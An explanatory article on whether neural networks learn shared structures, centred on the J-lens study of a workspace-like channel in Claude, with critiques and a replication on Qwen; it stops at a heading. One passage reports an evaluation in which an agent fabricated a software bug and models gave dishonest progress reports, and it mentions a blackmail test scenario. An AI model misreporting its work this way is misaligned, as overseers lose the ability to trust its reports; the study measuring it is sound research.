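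The location of these heads was less predictable. In the smallest model they formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and their relative depth varied considerably across model sizes. Trott concludes that the timing of such heads is systematic but their location is not. He measured only what the heads attend to, so the result doesn't show that they serve the same function in each run. *Start Making Sense(s)*, a 2025 study of heads that help resolve ambiguous words, likewise found similar development over training in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M.

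In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared every head instead of one type. They trained 26 configurations of GPT-like models, with 50 seeds for each design of two, four or eight layers and five for each version of GPT-2 small. For each head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention weights on the same prompts. They measured similarity as the cosine between the two heads' tables of weights, averaged over prompts. A head's score was the similarity of its best match, averaged over all the other runs. In one eight-layer model, this score was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In the models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was typically around the middle. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly.

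The absolute numbers are hard to interpret because two quite different heads can have a high cosine. Suppose one head spreads its weight evenly over all the tokens available to it, and another puts all its weight on the preceding token (except at the first token, which can only attend to itself). On a prompt of n tokens, the cosine between their tables is

√( (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n )

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues report that stability falls sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, and at least some of that fall could come from the measure itself. The dip in the middle layers has a similar complication. They also found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours in the same layer, while heads in the middle are more distinct. A head in an early layer can therefore score well even when its best match is not a true counterpart.

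The choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, affected how stable heads were across seeds. Replacing Adam with AdamW, a version that handles the gradual shrinking of weights separately, made heads considerably more stable in the eight- and twelve-layer models, with almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. So the degree to which heads recur depends partly on training settings that have little effect on performance. In deeper layers, removing an unstable head tended to harm predictions more than removing a stable one, although the correlations were small and noisy.

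### Circuits

Researchers rarely know the complete circuit behind a language model's behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether two models share the same circuit. Chughtai and colleagues avoided this problem by using small networks and a task with a known mathematical structure. Their networks learn to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations in which doing any two in a row is equivalent to doing a single operation from the set. One example is addition modulo 113, and another is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects.

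The wave method for addition is a special case of a general recipe. Mathematicians can represent each operation a by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks look up the matrices for the two inputs, multiply them, and score each candidate answer c:

ρ(a)·ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

score(c) = tr( ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹) )

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c. If c is the right answer, the product inside the brackets is the identity matrix, which gives the largest possible trace. For addition modulo 113, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle 2πka/113, and the score becomes 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is twice the earlier formula.

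A group usually has several basic representations, and a network can use any suitable selection of them. The main S5 network used two: a one-dimensional "sign" representation, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a four-dimensional "standard" representation, which distinguishes all 120 operations. Removing the sign component of ρ(ab) from the network's neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 0.0009, still very low, while removing the standard component raised it to 7.55, well above the 4.8 expected from random guessing.

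Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, with four seeds each, in both MLPs and transformers. In every case, the matrices of the representations the network learned accounted for at least 93% of the variance in its input and output weights, averaged over seeds. This supports weak universality, since all the networks' solutions belong to one describable family.

The networks learned different representations within the family. Over 50 seeds on S5, they most often learned the sign and standard representations, but some learned other four- or five-dimensional ones, and none learned the six-dimensional one. The number of representations also varied, and transformers consistently used fewer than MLPs despite having more parameters. The networks usually learned low-dimensional representations first. Strong universality therefore fails on this task even when only the seed changes,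 although some outcomes are much more likely than others.

Because of these differences, two networks that give the same answers could also need channels of different sizes. A d-dimensional representation is a d × d matrix, so passing it on takes up to d² directions: 1 for the sign representation, 16 for the standard one and 25 for a five-dimensional one. But group tasks have several more or less interchangeable solutions by construction, and predicting text may allow fewer. Chughtai and colleagues did not test language models.

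Even the algorithm may vary. Zhong and colleagues (2023) described two different algorithms for modular addition, and Gurnee and colleagues cite their work as evidence that a task can have several. The mathematics shows how this is possible. Place the inputs a and b on a circle, at the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113. The method above rotates one point by the angle of the other, which requires multiplication. A network can instead take the midpoint between them, which is

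cos(πk(a − b)/113) · ( cos(πk(a + b)/113), sin(πk(a + b)/113) )

The factor in front depends only on the difference between the inputs, and the rest only on their sum. The network can therefore find the answer from the line from the centre through the midpoint, without multiplying the inputs. This method works badly when a and b are almost opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre, so a network has to combine several values of k. The two methods start from the same circular arrangement of numbers and give the same answers, but they compute different intermediate quantities. Both fit weak universality only if the "family" of solutions is defined broadly enough.

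### Connections between layers

Matching heads does not establish that they communicate in the same way. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) is closer to the question of channels because it studies the subspaces through which heads in different layers pass information. These subspaces have low rank, so a few directions carry most of the connection. The product of the reading and writing weights, W_I·W_O, is a sum of terms that each map one direction in the writing head's output to one direction in the reading head's input, with a strength σ. If three of the strengths are large and the rest are close to zero, the channel is effectively three-dimensional.

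In principle, such channels are easier to compare across seeds than the stream itself. Since W_I·W_O does not depend on the stream's coordinates, researchers could compare the number of strong terms without aligning the two models. They would need to align the models only to check whether the channels carry the same content.

The seed comparison by Bali and colleagues does not answer this question, because attention weights show which positions a head draws on but not which directions of the stream it uses. They did find that the residual stream was more similar across seeds than the heads that feed into it, and they suggest that different heads may add up to much the same content. That would support the idea of a shared channel. However, they measured the stream with ordinary CKA and the heads with the cosine of attention weights, so the stream's higher score does not necessarily mean closer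 agreement. CKA also gives the most weight to directions along which activations vary most, so a three-dimensional channel with little variance could change completely between seeds and hardly affect the score.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features among directions instead. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to rebuild a trained model's activations from a few ingredients at a time. For an activation h, it computes

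z = f(W_e·h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d·z + b_d

where z is a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each entry of z is called a latent. The matching column of W_d is a direction in the model's activation space, and researchers treat it as a candidate feature. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping z sparse. One way is to add a penalty on the sum of the entries of z (the L1 penalty), and another, called TopK, is to keep only the k largest entries and set the rest to zero.

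According to Nandan and colleagues, Lan and colleagues (2025) compared these features across different language models and found significant alignment. This would be evidence of considerable universality if autoencoders find the features that models really use.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. With about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models, two datasets and several autoencoder designs. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK ones, even at equal sparsity. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up activation space but not a complete and universal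 list of what the model uses.

The overlap can be much smaller under a strict matching rule. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counts two features as the same only if each is the other's nearest neighbour and the cosine between them is at least 0.7. The features came from TopK autoencoders with eight times as many latents as the model has dimensions. Across seeds, 2.7% of features matched for an intact Gemma 3 model and 2.3% for an intact Llama. The range was 1.1% to 3.9% when versions of the models with some weights removed were included. The paper attributes the low rate to the many equivalent ways of splitting the same activations into sparse parts.

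Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one appears in an autoencoder trained with another seed. The features that did not reappear were concentrated in subspaces with relatively few dimensions, and those subspaces did reappear. In a synthetic test with known features, autoencoders recovered the right subspace but learned different directions within it. Each unstable feature had little effect on the model by itself.

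A small example shows how a subspace can match perfectly when none of its features do. Suppose a model's activations spread evenly in every direction of a four-dimensional space. One autoencoder might describe the space with the four axes. Another might use these four directions, which are also at right angles to each other:

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

Each of them has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis. No pair reaches the threshold of 0.7, so no features count as shared, even though both sets span the same space. This is how Lan and colleagues could find alignment between whole sets of features while Paulo and Belrose found that most individual features differ.

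Each autoencoder study compares two descriptions of a single model, so these studies do not show that separately trained models differ. They do limit how well autoencoders can be used to compare models. If two autoencoders trained on one model share only 30% of their features, a similar figure for two different models would not be evidence that the models differ. Comparisons of subspaces would be less affected by this problem, as would comparisons of directions that come with labels, such as the vocabulary tokens that two language models share.

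## How was a workspace-like channel found in a language model?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for a shared channel in Claude by starting from the tokens in its vocabulary. For each token, they computed the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token. Each direction is therefore tied to a token from the start, whereas researchers have to work out what a sparse autoencoder's directions stand for after finding them. The idea came from psychology, where the usual sign that someone is conscious of something is that they can put it into words. If a language model has a workspace, its contents should therefore be things the model could say. The researchers then tested whether these directions also had the other properties of a workspace.

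### The Jacobian lens

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts with a small change to the residual stream at position i and layer l. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at position i. Attention heads also carry it forward, so it alters the final vectors at later positions j as well. If the change is small enough, its effects are proportional to it, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes them:

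∂h(j, final) / ∂h(i, l), for j ≥ i

The entry in row a and column b is the rate at which entry a of the final vector changes with entry b of the earlier vector.

This matrix differs from text to text and from position to position. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which they drew from material similar to the model's training data:

J_l = average over texts, i and j ≥ i of ∂h(j, final) / ∂h(i, l)

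This gives one square matrix, J_l, for each layer l. Multiplying J_l by the unembedding W_U converts effects on the final vector into effects on token scores. The row of W_U·J_l for token w is the J-lens vector v_w. If we ignore the final normalisation, adding a small vector u to the stream at layer l changes the score of w by about v_w·u on average. For a given length of u, the score rises most when u points in the same direction as v_w.

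To read an activation h, one applies the same matrices to it:

lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_l · h) )

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result ranks the whole vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the top 10 or 25 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the default lens follows the effect only as far as the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

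The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single text mixes what an activation represents with how the model uses it in that text. Suppose a direction represents spiders, and pushing along it raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of ten texts. In one text, which contains a question about how many legs the animal has, the push also raises the score of "8" by 3. From that text alone, the direction would seem to mean "8". Averaged over all ten texts, the push raises "spider" by 1 and "8" by only 0.3.

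Two older methods also turn intermediate activations into ranked lists of tokens. The logit lens multiplies the stream directly by the unembedding, which amounts to replacing J_l with the identity matrix. This assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer, which is a reasonable approximation near the end of the model but a poor one earlier. The tuned lens corrects for the change of coordinates by learning a separate map for each layer. Because each map is trained to match the model's final prediction, the tuned lens tends to show the answer before the model has computed it. On one question with the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but only meaningless fragments before 58%.

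Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that appeared neither in the text nor in the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. It beat both older methods even when averaged over just 10 texts. However, it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, so a lens that predicts the output well can still be poor at identifying the intermediate steps.

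### From vectors to a space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors can together span the entire stream. One can then write any activation as a sum of J-lens vectors, usually in many ways, so the mere existence of such a sum says nothing about the activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space by sparsity. It contains only the points that one can reach by adding up a few J-lens vectors with coefficients that are zero or positive. For any activation h, an algorithm looks for the best approximation of this kind:

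h = Σ c_w·v_w + r, with all c_w ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

The sum is the J-space component of h, and r is the remainder.

In a two-dimensional stream with a vocabulary of three tokens, the J-lens vectors might be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The point in it nearest to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), which accounts for 90% of the activation's squared length and leaves a remainder of (0, 1). If k is 2, the J-space is the whole plane, because every point is a weighted sum of two of the vectors. The definition is therefore only informative when k is small compared with the number of dimensions. The researchers call their choice of k somewhat arbitrary. They usually keep it to 25 or less because about that many vectors are active at once. The J-space component then accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in Claude's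 activations.

### Swapping two concepts

Most of the causal tests exchange one concept for another. For a source token s and a target token t, the procedure puts the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t], estimates how much of each the activation contains, and exchanges the two amounts:

c = V†·h

h_new = h + V·(σ(c) − c)

V† is the pseudoinverse of V, which gives the best-fitting pair of coefficients even when the two vectors are not at right angles. σ swaps the two entries of c. Suppose v_s for "France" is (1, 0, 0) and v_t for "China" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (5.6, 0.8, 2) then contains 5 units of "France", 1 unit of "China" and an unrelated component of 2 in the third dimension. After the swap, it contains 1 unit of "France", 5 units of "China" and the same unrelated component, so it becomes (4, 4, 2).

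Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler version:

h_new = h + (c_s − c_t)·(v_t − v_s)

So the size of the edit depends on how much more of the source than the target the activation originally contained. If the lens detects little of either, the swap changes almost nothing.

### Can the model report what the channel contains?

In the simplest test, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a given category, such as a sport, and then to name it. They read the lens just before the answer. In one case "Soccer" was strongly active, and the model gave that answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" vector with the "Rugby" vector at every position, it answered "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues from this that the J-space affects the model's answers, unlike a scoreboard, which only tracks a game. But the result is not very surprising,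 because the method picks the "Rugby" vector for its tendency to make the model say "Rugby".

Another experiment is harder to explain in this way. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it detected. While the model processed the question, they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to its activations. The model produced the word only at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. It named the implanted concept in most trials.

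The researchers checked whether the rest of the activation could support reports equally well. They built a vector for each concept without using the lens. To do this, they recorded the stream just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component (with k = 16) and the remainder. The J-space component contained only 6–7% of the variance. After scaling both parts to the same size, they repeated the category test over 14 categories. Swapping the J-space components put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders and 88% for the J-lens vectors.

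### Can the model hold a concept on instruction?

To test control, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 instead of concentrating on fruit, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" at later layers. Neither task showed up in the copied sentence. The target concepts almost never appeared in the lens without such instructions.

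However, a comparison in the appendix weakens this evidence of control. Mentioning the concept in the prompt, without any instruction, placed it in the J-space almost as often as asking the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept differed little from just mentioning it. The concept's presence fell well below that level only when the prompt described it as irrelevant. Much of the effect in the fruit and arithmetic tests could therefore be priming.

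A further test avoids some of this problem by measuring what else the instruction changes. The researchers gave the model a piece of JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They measured how strongly the J-lens showed "python" and how far the rest of the activation (with its J-space component removed) moved towards its usual state for real Python code. Across four kinds of property, with 24 examples of each, the instruction typically raised the J-lens measure by several standard deviations and changed the other measure by no more than about one. Text that really had the property moved the other measure by three to six standard deviations. Priming could still explain why the word appears, but the J-space clearly responds to such instructions in a way that the model's ordinary encoding of the text does not.

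### Do silent steps pass through it?

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. At intermediate layers, the lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 prompts with a known intermediate step, replacing the concept in that step with another from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became Sonnet 4.5's most likely output in 70% of trials.

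Swapping intermediate concepts, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the explanation that the "spider" vector already contains some of the direction for "8", so that swapping it for "ant" also partly swaps "8" for "6". If that were so, both swaps should work at the same layers.

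Arithmetic provides a better check. Given "(4+17)*2+7=", the model computes 21, then 42, then 49. Swapping in 63 for 42 made 70 the most likely answer, which is 63 + 7. Swapping in 63 for 21 made it 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers depending on which operations remained, so the swap cannot simply have pushed the model towards a fixed output. Swapping out the inputs 4 and 17 had almost no effect. The first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, and only its result appears there.

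The researchers then split the representation of the intermediate step in the same way as the concept vectors. They estimated each representation without the lens, by averaging activations over various prompts that implied the same step. With k = 25, the J-space component typically explained 10–15% of the representation's variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item among the top five answers | Silent step: matching answer ranked first |
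|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder had a substantial effect on reasoning, but most of it disappeared when the researchers stopped the remainder from changing the J-space at other layers and positions. Later layers apparently derive the concept again from the remainder and write it into the J-space, where it influences the answer.

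### Can many operations use the same content?

Anthropic reports that the France-to-China swap changed the currency to yuan, in addition to changing the answers about the capital, language and continent. The company argues that a single edit could not have had all these effects if each type of question relied on its own copy of the country. This is too strong, because editing a single direction that overlapped with several copies would change all of them. But the result does show that editing one pair of directions is enough to change all four answers.

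The full test made 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The matching answer came first in 76 swaps (40%), and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, compared with 34 of the 96 month and animal swaps and none of the 48 number-word swaps. So the evidence that many operations read the same content is strong for countries and much weaker for the other categories.

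Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps tended to fail when the source concept was only weakly present in the J-space beforehand. The simplified swap formula explains at least part of this, since a weak source produces a very small edit. The failures therefore don't prove that the model uses separate private connections for numbers. It might handle small numbers outside the J-space, as the researchers suggest, or it might represent them in directions that the lens vectors for number words miss. The arithmetic experiment shows that at least some computed numbers pass through the channel.

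### What can the model do without it?

In global workspace theory, practised skills can run without the workspace. One experiment used Spanish prose to test for the same division in Claude. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model say that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. Over eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, although the swap affected only some of them. A concept's presence in the J-space therefore doesn't prove that the model is using it there.

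An experiment with line lengths gave a similar result. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, the model has to track the number of characters in each line. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke its lines. When the model was asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model had the count available in every case, but moved it into the J-space only when it had to answer a question about it.

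In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, over a band of layers, while the model worked on fourteen tasks. To avoid blocking the answer itself, they kept the vectors for any tokens among the intact model's ten most likely outputs at that position. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment and grammar judgements, finding the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. Scores fell well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on multi-step questions, analogies, summaries, translation, trivia, decoding a cipher and writing sonnets.

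The two groups of tasks also differ in whether the model has to produce its own words. The damaged tasks mostly require this, while the unaffected ones ask it to choose between options or find words in a text. Removing directions for words might simply make it harder to produce words, since sparing the next few candidates doesn't protect words the model will need later. But on mathematics problems, the model was much less affected when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, even though writing out the working takes many more words. This counts against that explanation and fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results that the model has not written down.

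The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet predict whether a new task will use the channel, which they call the J-space. They say one could define "automatic" processing as whatever still works without the J-space, but then the claim that automatic processing doesn't need the J-space would be true by definition.

### Is the result built into the method?

A lens made from output words will find content that the model can put into words, whether or not the model has anything like a workspace. Erik Hoel criticized the study in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he considers the account trivial and unfalsifiable as a theory of consciousness. He argues that it drops most requirements for a global workspace except "things that naturally go along with reportability", and points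 out that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure.

Gurnee and colleagues accept that the way the lens is constructed guarantees some link to verbal report, but they reply that they selected the directions for this property alone and then found that they also had the others. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, also stress that the division arose although training does not explicitly promote it. They helped develop global workspace theory, and Anthropic invited their commentary, as its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains. They also discussed the work with one of its authors while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their assessment is informed, but it is not an independent replication.

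For the report test, the objection is largely right. The decomposition leaves a remainder roughly perpendicular to the J-lens vectors it selects. By the definition of those vectors, the remainder then has almost no average first-order effect on the scores of the corresponding words. The method therefore almost guarantees that the remainder will rarely change the model's reports. The gap between 59% and 5% mainly confirms that an average effect over unrelated texts predicts the effect in a particular text well.

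The reasoning tests are different, because the "ant" vector is constructed from the word "ant" and not the number 6. The logit lens and the tuned lens also assign directions to output words, but swaps along their directions changed the model's conclusions substantially less often, and removing those directions on multi-step questions disturbed the output only about half as much. So being derived from output words is not enough to give a direction this role in reasoning. Hoel's point about the logit lens even strengthens the case for the structure, since it means that the structure does not depend on one method, although both methods use the unembedding.

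In an experiment on avoiding words, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a concept, for example a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. They asked it either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe. Removing the "France" vector in the channel's earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But across 63 such items, removing the implied concept's vector made the model about five times as likely to name that concept when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the vector of another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. The "France" vector therefore seems to carry information that the model needs in order to rule France out, because removing a mere impulse to say "France" should have made the word less likely.

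The researchers also predicted that, if silent reasoning uses the same representations as speech, training a model to say certain things when asked to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody asks it to. They took unfinished task transcripts, added a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it only on the text of an ethical reflection. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, and asked for a progress report. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens vectors related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without this training. On a second test, with role-play instructions that encouraged deception, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement. The removal experiment shows that these vectors carried most of the change on the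 first test, though training on ethical text could also have improved behaviour in other ways.

The reply therefore succeeds against the claim that the lens could only have found reportable content, but it is weaker against the claim that the other properties tend to come with reportability. A model trained on text may store many facts in connection with words, so a representation close to the word "spider" would be useful both for saying "spider" and for finding out how many legs spiders have. If so, the tests of report, reasoning and reuse are not independent evidence for a workspace, because this one fact about language models could explain the results of all three. The channel would still be shared in the sense that matters for comparing networks, but there would be less reason to compare it with the brain.

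The method also cannot rule out another channel whose contents are not word-like, since it only searches among directions for words. The explainer *J-Space* concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Concepts without a token of their own

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has no single vector for a concept whose name takes up several tokens. In a test scenario about blackmail, it showed only the fragment "black", and for a question that depended on photosynthesis, it showed "phot". It also returns an unstructured list, so if "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, it does not show how the model relates them.

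Gurnee and colleagues tried to get round the first limitation with what they call the template lens. They chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each that stop just before the word would come. They then compared the average activation at the end of these passages, μ_w, with the average over all words, μ:

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ_w − μ)

Σ describes how activations vary across the passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The vector t_w points in the direction that best distinguishes contexts where the word w is about to appear from those where it isn't. Swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. Over 126 multi-step prompts, the J-lens found fewer of the intermediate concepts as their names got longer, while the template lens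 did about equally well at every length. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes showed the answer too early.

Because the J-lens only covers single tokens, it allows direct comparisons between models only for tokens that both vocabularies contain. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so a word that has its own J-lens vector in one model may be split into several tokens in another.

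## Do other models have a workspace-like channel?

Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the J-space behaves like a workspace only in a band of layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Where the band begins, the J-lens vectors spread over many more dimensions than in earlier layers, and the lens starts to show the same word at neighbouring positions. The geometry of the vectors also settles there and changes little from layer to layer until the band ends, so a comparison of the layers with CKA shows the band as a block of similar layers.

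Researchers have looked for these marks, and for the effects of swapping concepts, in models increasingly different from Sonnet 4.5. These models all differ in more than their random seed, so the results cannot show how much the channel would change if Anthropic trained the same model again. Repeated training runs such as PolyPythias, which Trott used to study attention heads, could be used to test this in small models.

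### Other Claude models

Gurnee and colleagues checked their key results from Sonnet 4.5 on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6. The multi-step arithmetic example comes from Opus 4.5, according to *J-Space*. All these models have the same developer and probably share much of their data and design, so we should expect some agreement.

In a test of control, models were told to hold something in mind while they copied or read a text. The target appeared in the lens more often in larger models than in smaller ones. Smaller models may have a weaker channel, or they may be worse at doing two things at once, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

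Haiku 4.5 differed more clearly when the researchers removed part of the J-space. They asked the models to narrate their stream of consciousness and removed the ten most active J-lens vectors between 38% and 54% of the way through the network. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still wrote fluently, but in a detached, mechanical style with far less language about experience. Other disturbances of the same size had little effect. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its style changed. The J-space may be harder to separate from ordinary language processing in a small model. But if Haiku's residual stream is narrower, as is usual in smaller models, removing ten directions is a more drastic intervention.

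Gurnee and colleagues also note that the edges of the band are more gradual in some models, and that the band sometimes contains smaller blocks. They warn that their plots exaggerate how sharp the edges are, because the plots show only 25 evenly spaced layers. In a model with 100 layers, a change spread over four layers would look like a single step.

### A replication on Qwen

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. He reports the results in the commentary that Anthropic invited. The model has 27 billion parameters and 64 layers, and anyone can download its weights. Anthropic had sent them an advance draft, but they built their own lens from 25 texts and had to create new datasets suited to Qwen's abilities.

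| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept on instruction | Moderate success |
| Geometry of J-lens vectors across layers | Similar blocks, but less clean; the middle band looks like two or three overlapping ones |
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Prompts with typos | Replicated |
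| Associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked far above others |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect; swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda counts the association test as a success because his dataset accepted only one correct word per prompt. He says the two failed tests may have failed because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is less capable. If Qwen can't do a calculation without writing out its working, there is no intermediate result for the lens to find. So a failure would be evidence against the channel only on problems that Qwen solves without writing out its working.

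The scores for reading concepts also need some care. The team summarised them with the harmonic mean of the rank,

H = n / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

where r is the position of the right concept in the lens's list for each of n prompts. If the lens ranks the concept first on one prompt and thousandth on three others, H is about 4. A good score can therefore come from a few clear readings and many misses.

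The result on two-step questions matters most, because Nanda has an alternative explanation for it. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might identify France and then look up its capital. But it might instead work out separately that the topic is French and that the answer should be a capital, and add the two together. Suppose the vectors for capitals are the vectors for countries plus a common direction u:

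v_Paris = v_France + u

v_Beijing = v_China + u

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

v_Beijing − v_Paris = v_China − v_France

Swapping the countries would then push the activation in exactly the same direction as swapping the capitals. The answer could change from Paris to Beijing even if the model never looked up a capital.

In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation. In Qwen, it did not take effect earlier. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are related in this simple way. That is plausible, but silent two-step reasoning in Qwen's J-space remains unproven. The multilingual, typo and association tests provide better evidence, and Nanda says he cannot explain their results as mere changes to the predicted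 next token.

An inaccurate lens could also explain some of the weak effects. Nanda expects errors in the J-lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for readings. Removing a slightly wrong direction leaves part of the concept behind, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also amplifies the error. But the small number of texts used to make the lens is unlikely to be the main problem, since 10 were enough to make a good one for Claude.

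Nanda concludes that he has replicated the core claims and that models keep intermediate results in what he calls a "cognitive space", as he had suspected before reading the study. He is less sure about the finer structural details, some of which he thinks may not carry over to other models, and he takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace. His results support the existence of directions in Qwen that hold unspoken concepts and influence its output, but they do not yet establish a channel with all the properties reported for Claude.

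His team also built a lens for a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from only four texts. Building it took about an hour on eight graphics processors. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, but the team did not check it carefully.

### Other open models

The same kind of reading has worked on a much smaller model. *J-Space* tested Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model from Google, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, and then showed "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This agrees with the results on Claude, but it comes from a single prompt, and a reading does not show that the model uses the concept.

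*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* summarises several further studies of open models. In one, Kawada and Kellis (2026) compared runs in which Llama and Qwen models accepted an answer supplied in the prompt with runs in which they did not. They split the activations into the part that J-lens vectors could reconstruct and the remainder, then swapped one part at a time between the two kinds of run. Swapping the J-lens part did not change how often the models accepted the supplied answer, but swapping the remainder made them accept it less often.

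Deciding whether to rely on evidence in a prompt looks like flexible reasoning, so it might have been expected to depend on the J-space. But the J-space could still hold the candidate answers while other directions determine which source the model relies on. The result limits the role we can attribute to the channel in these models, but it does not show that they lack one.

### Vision-language models

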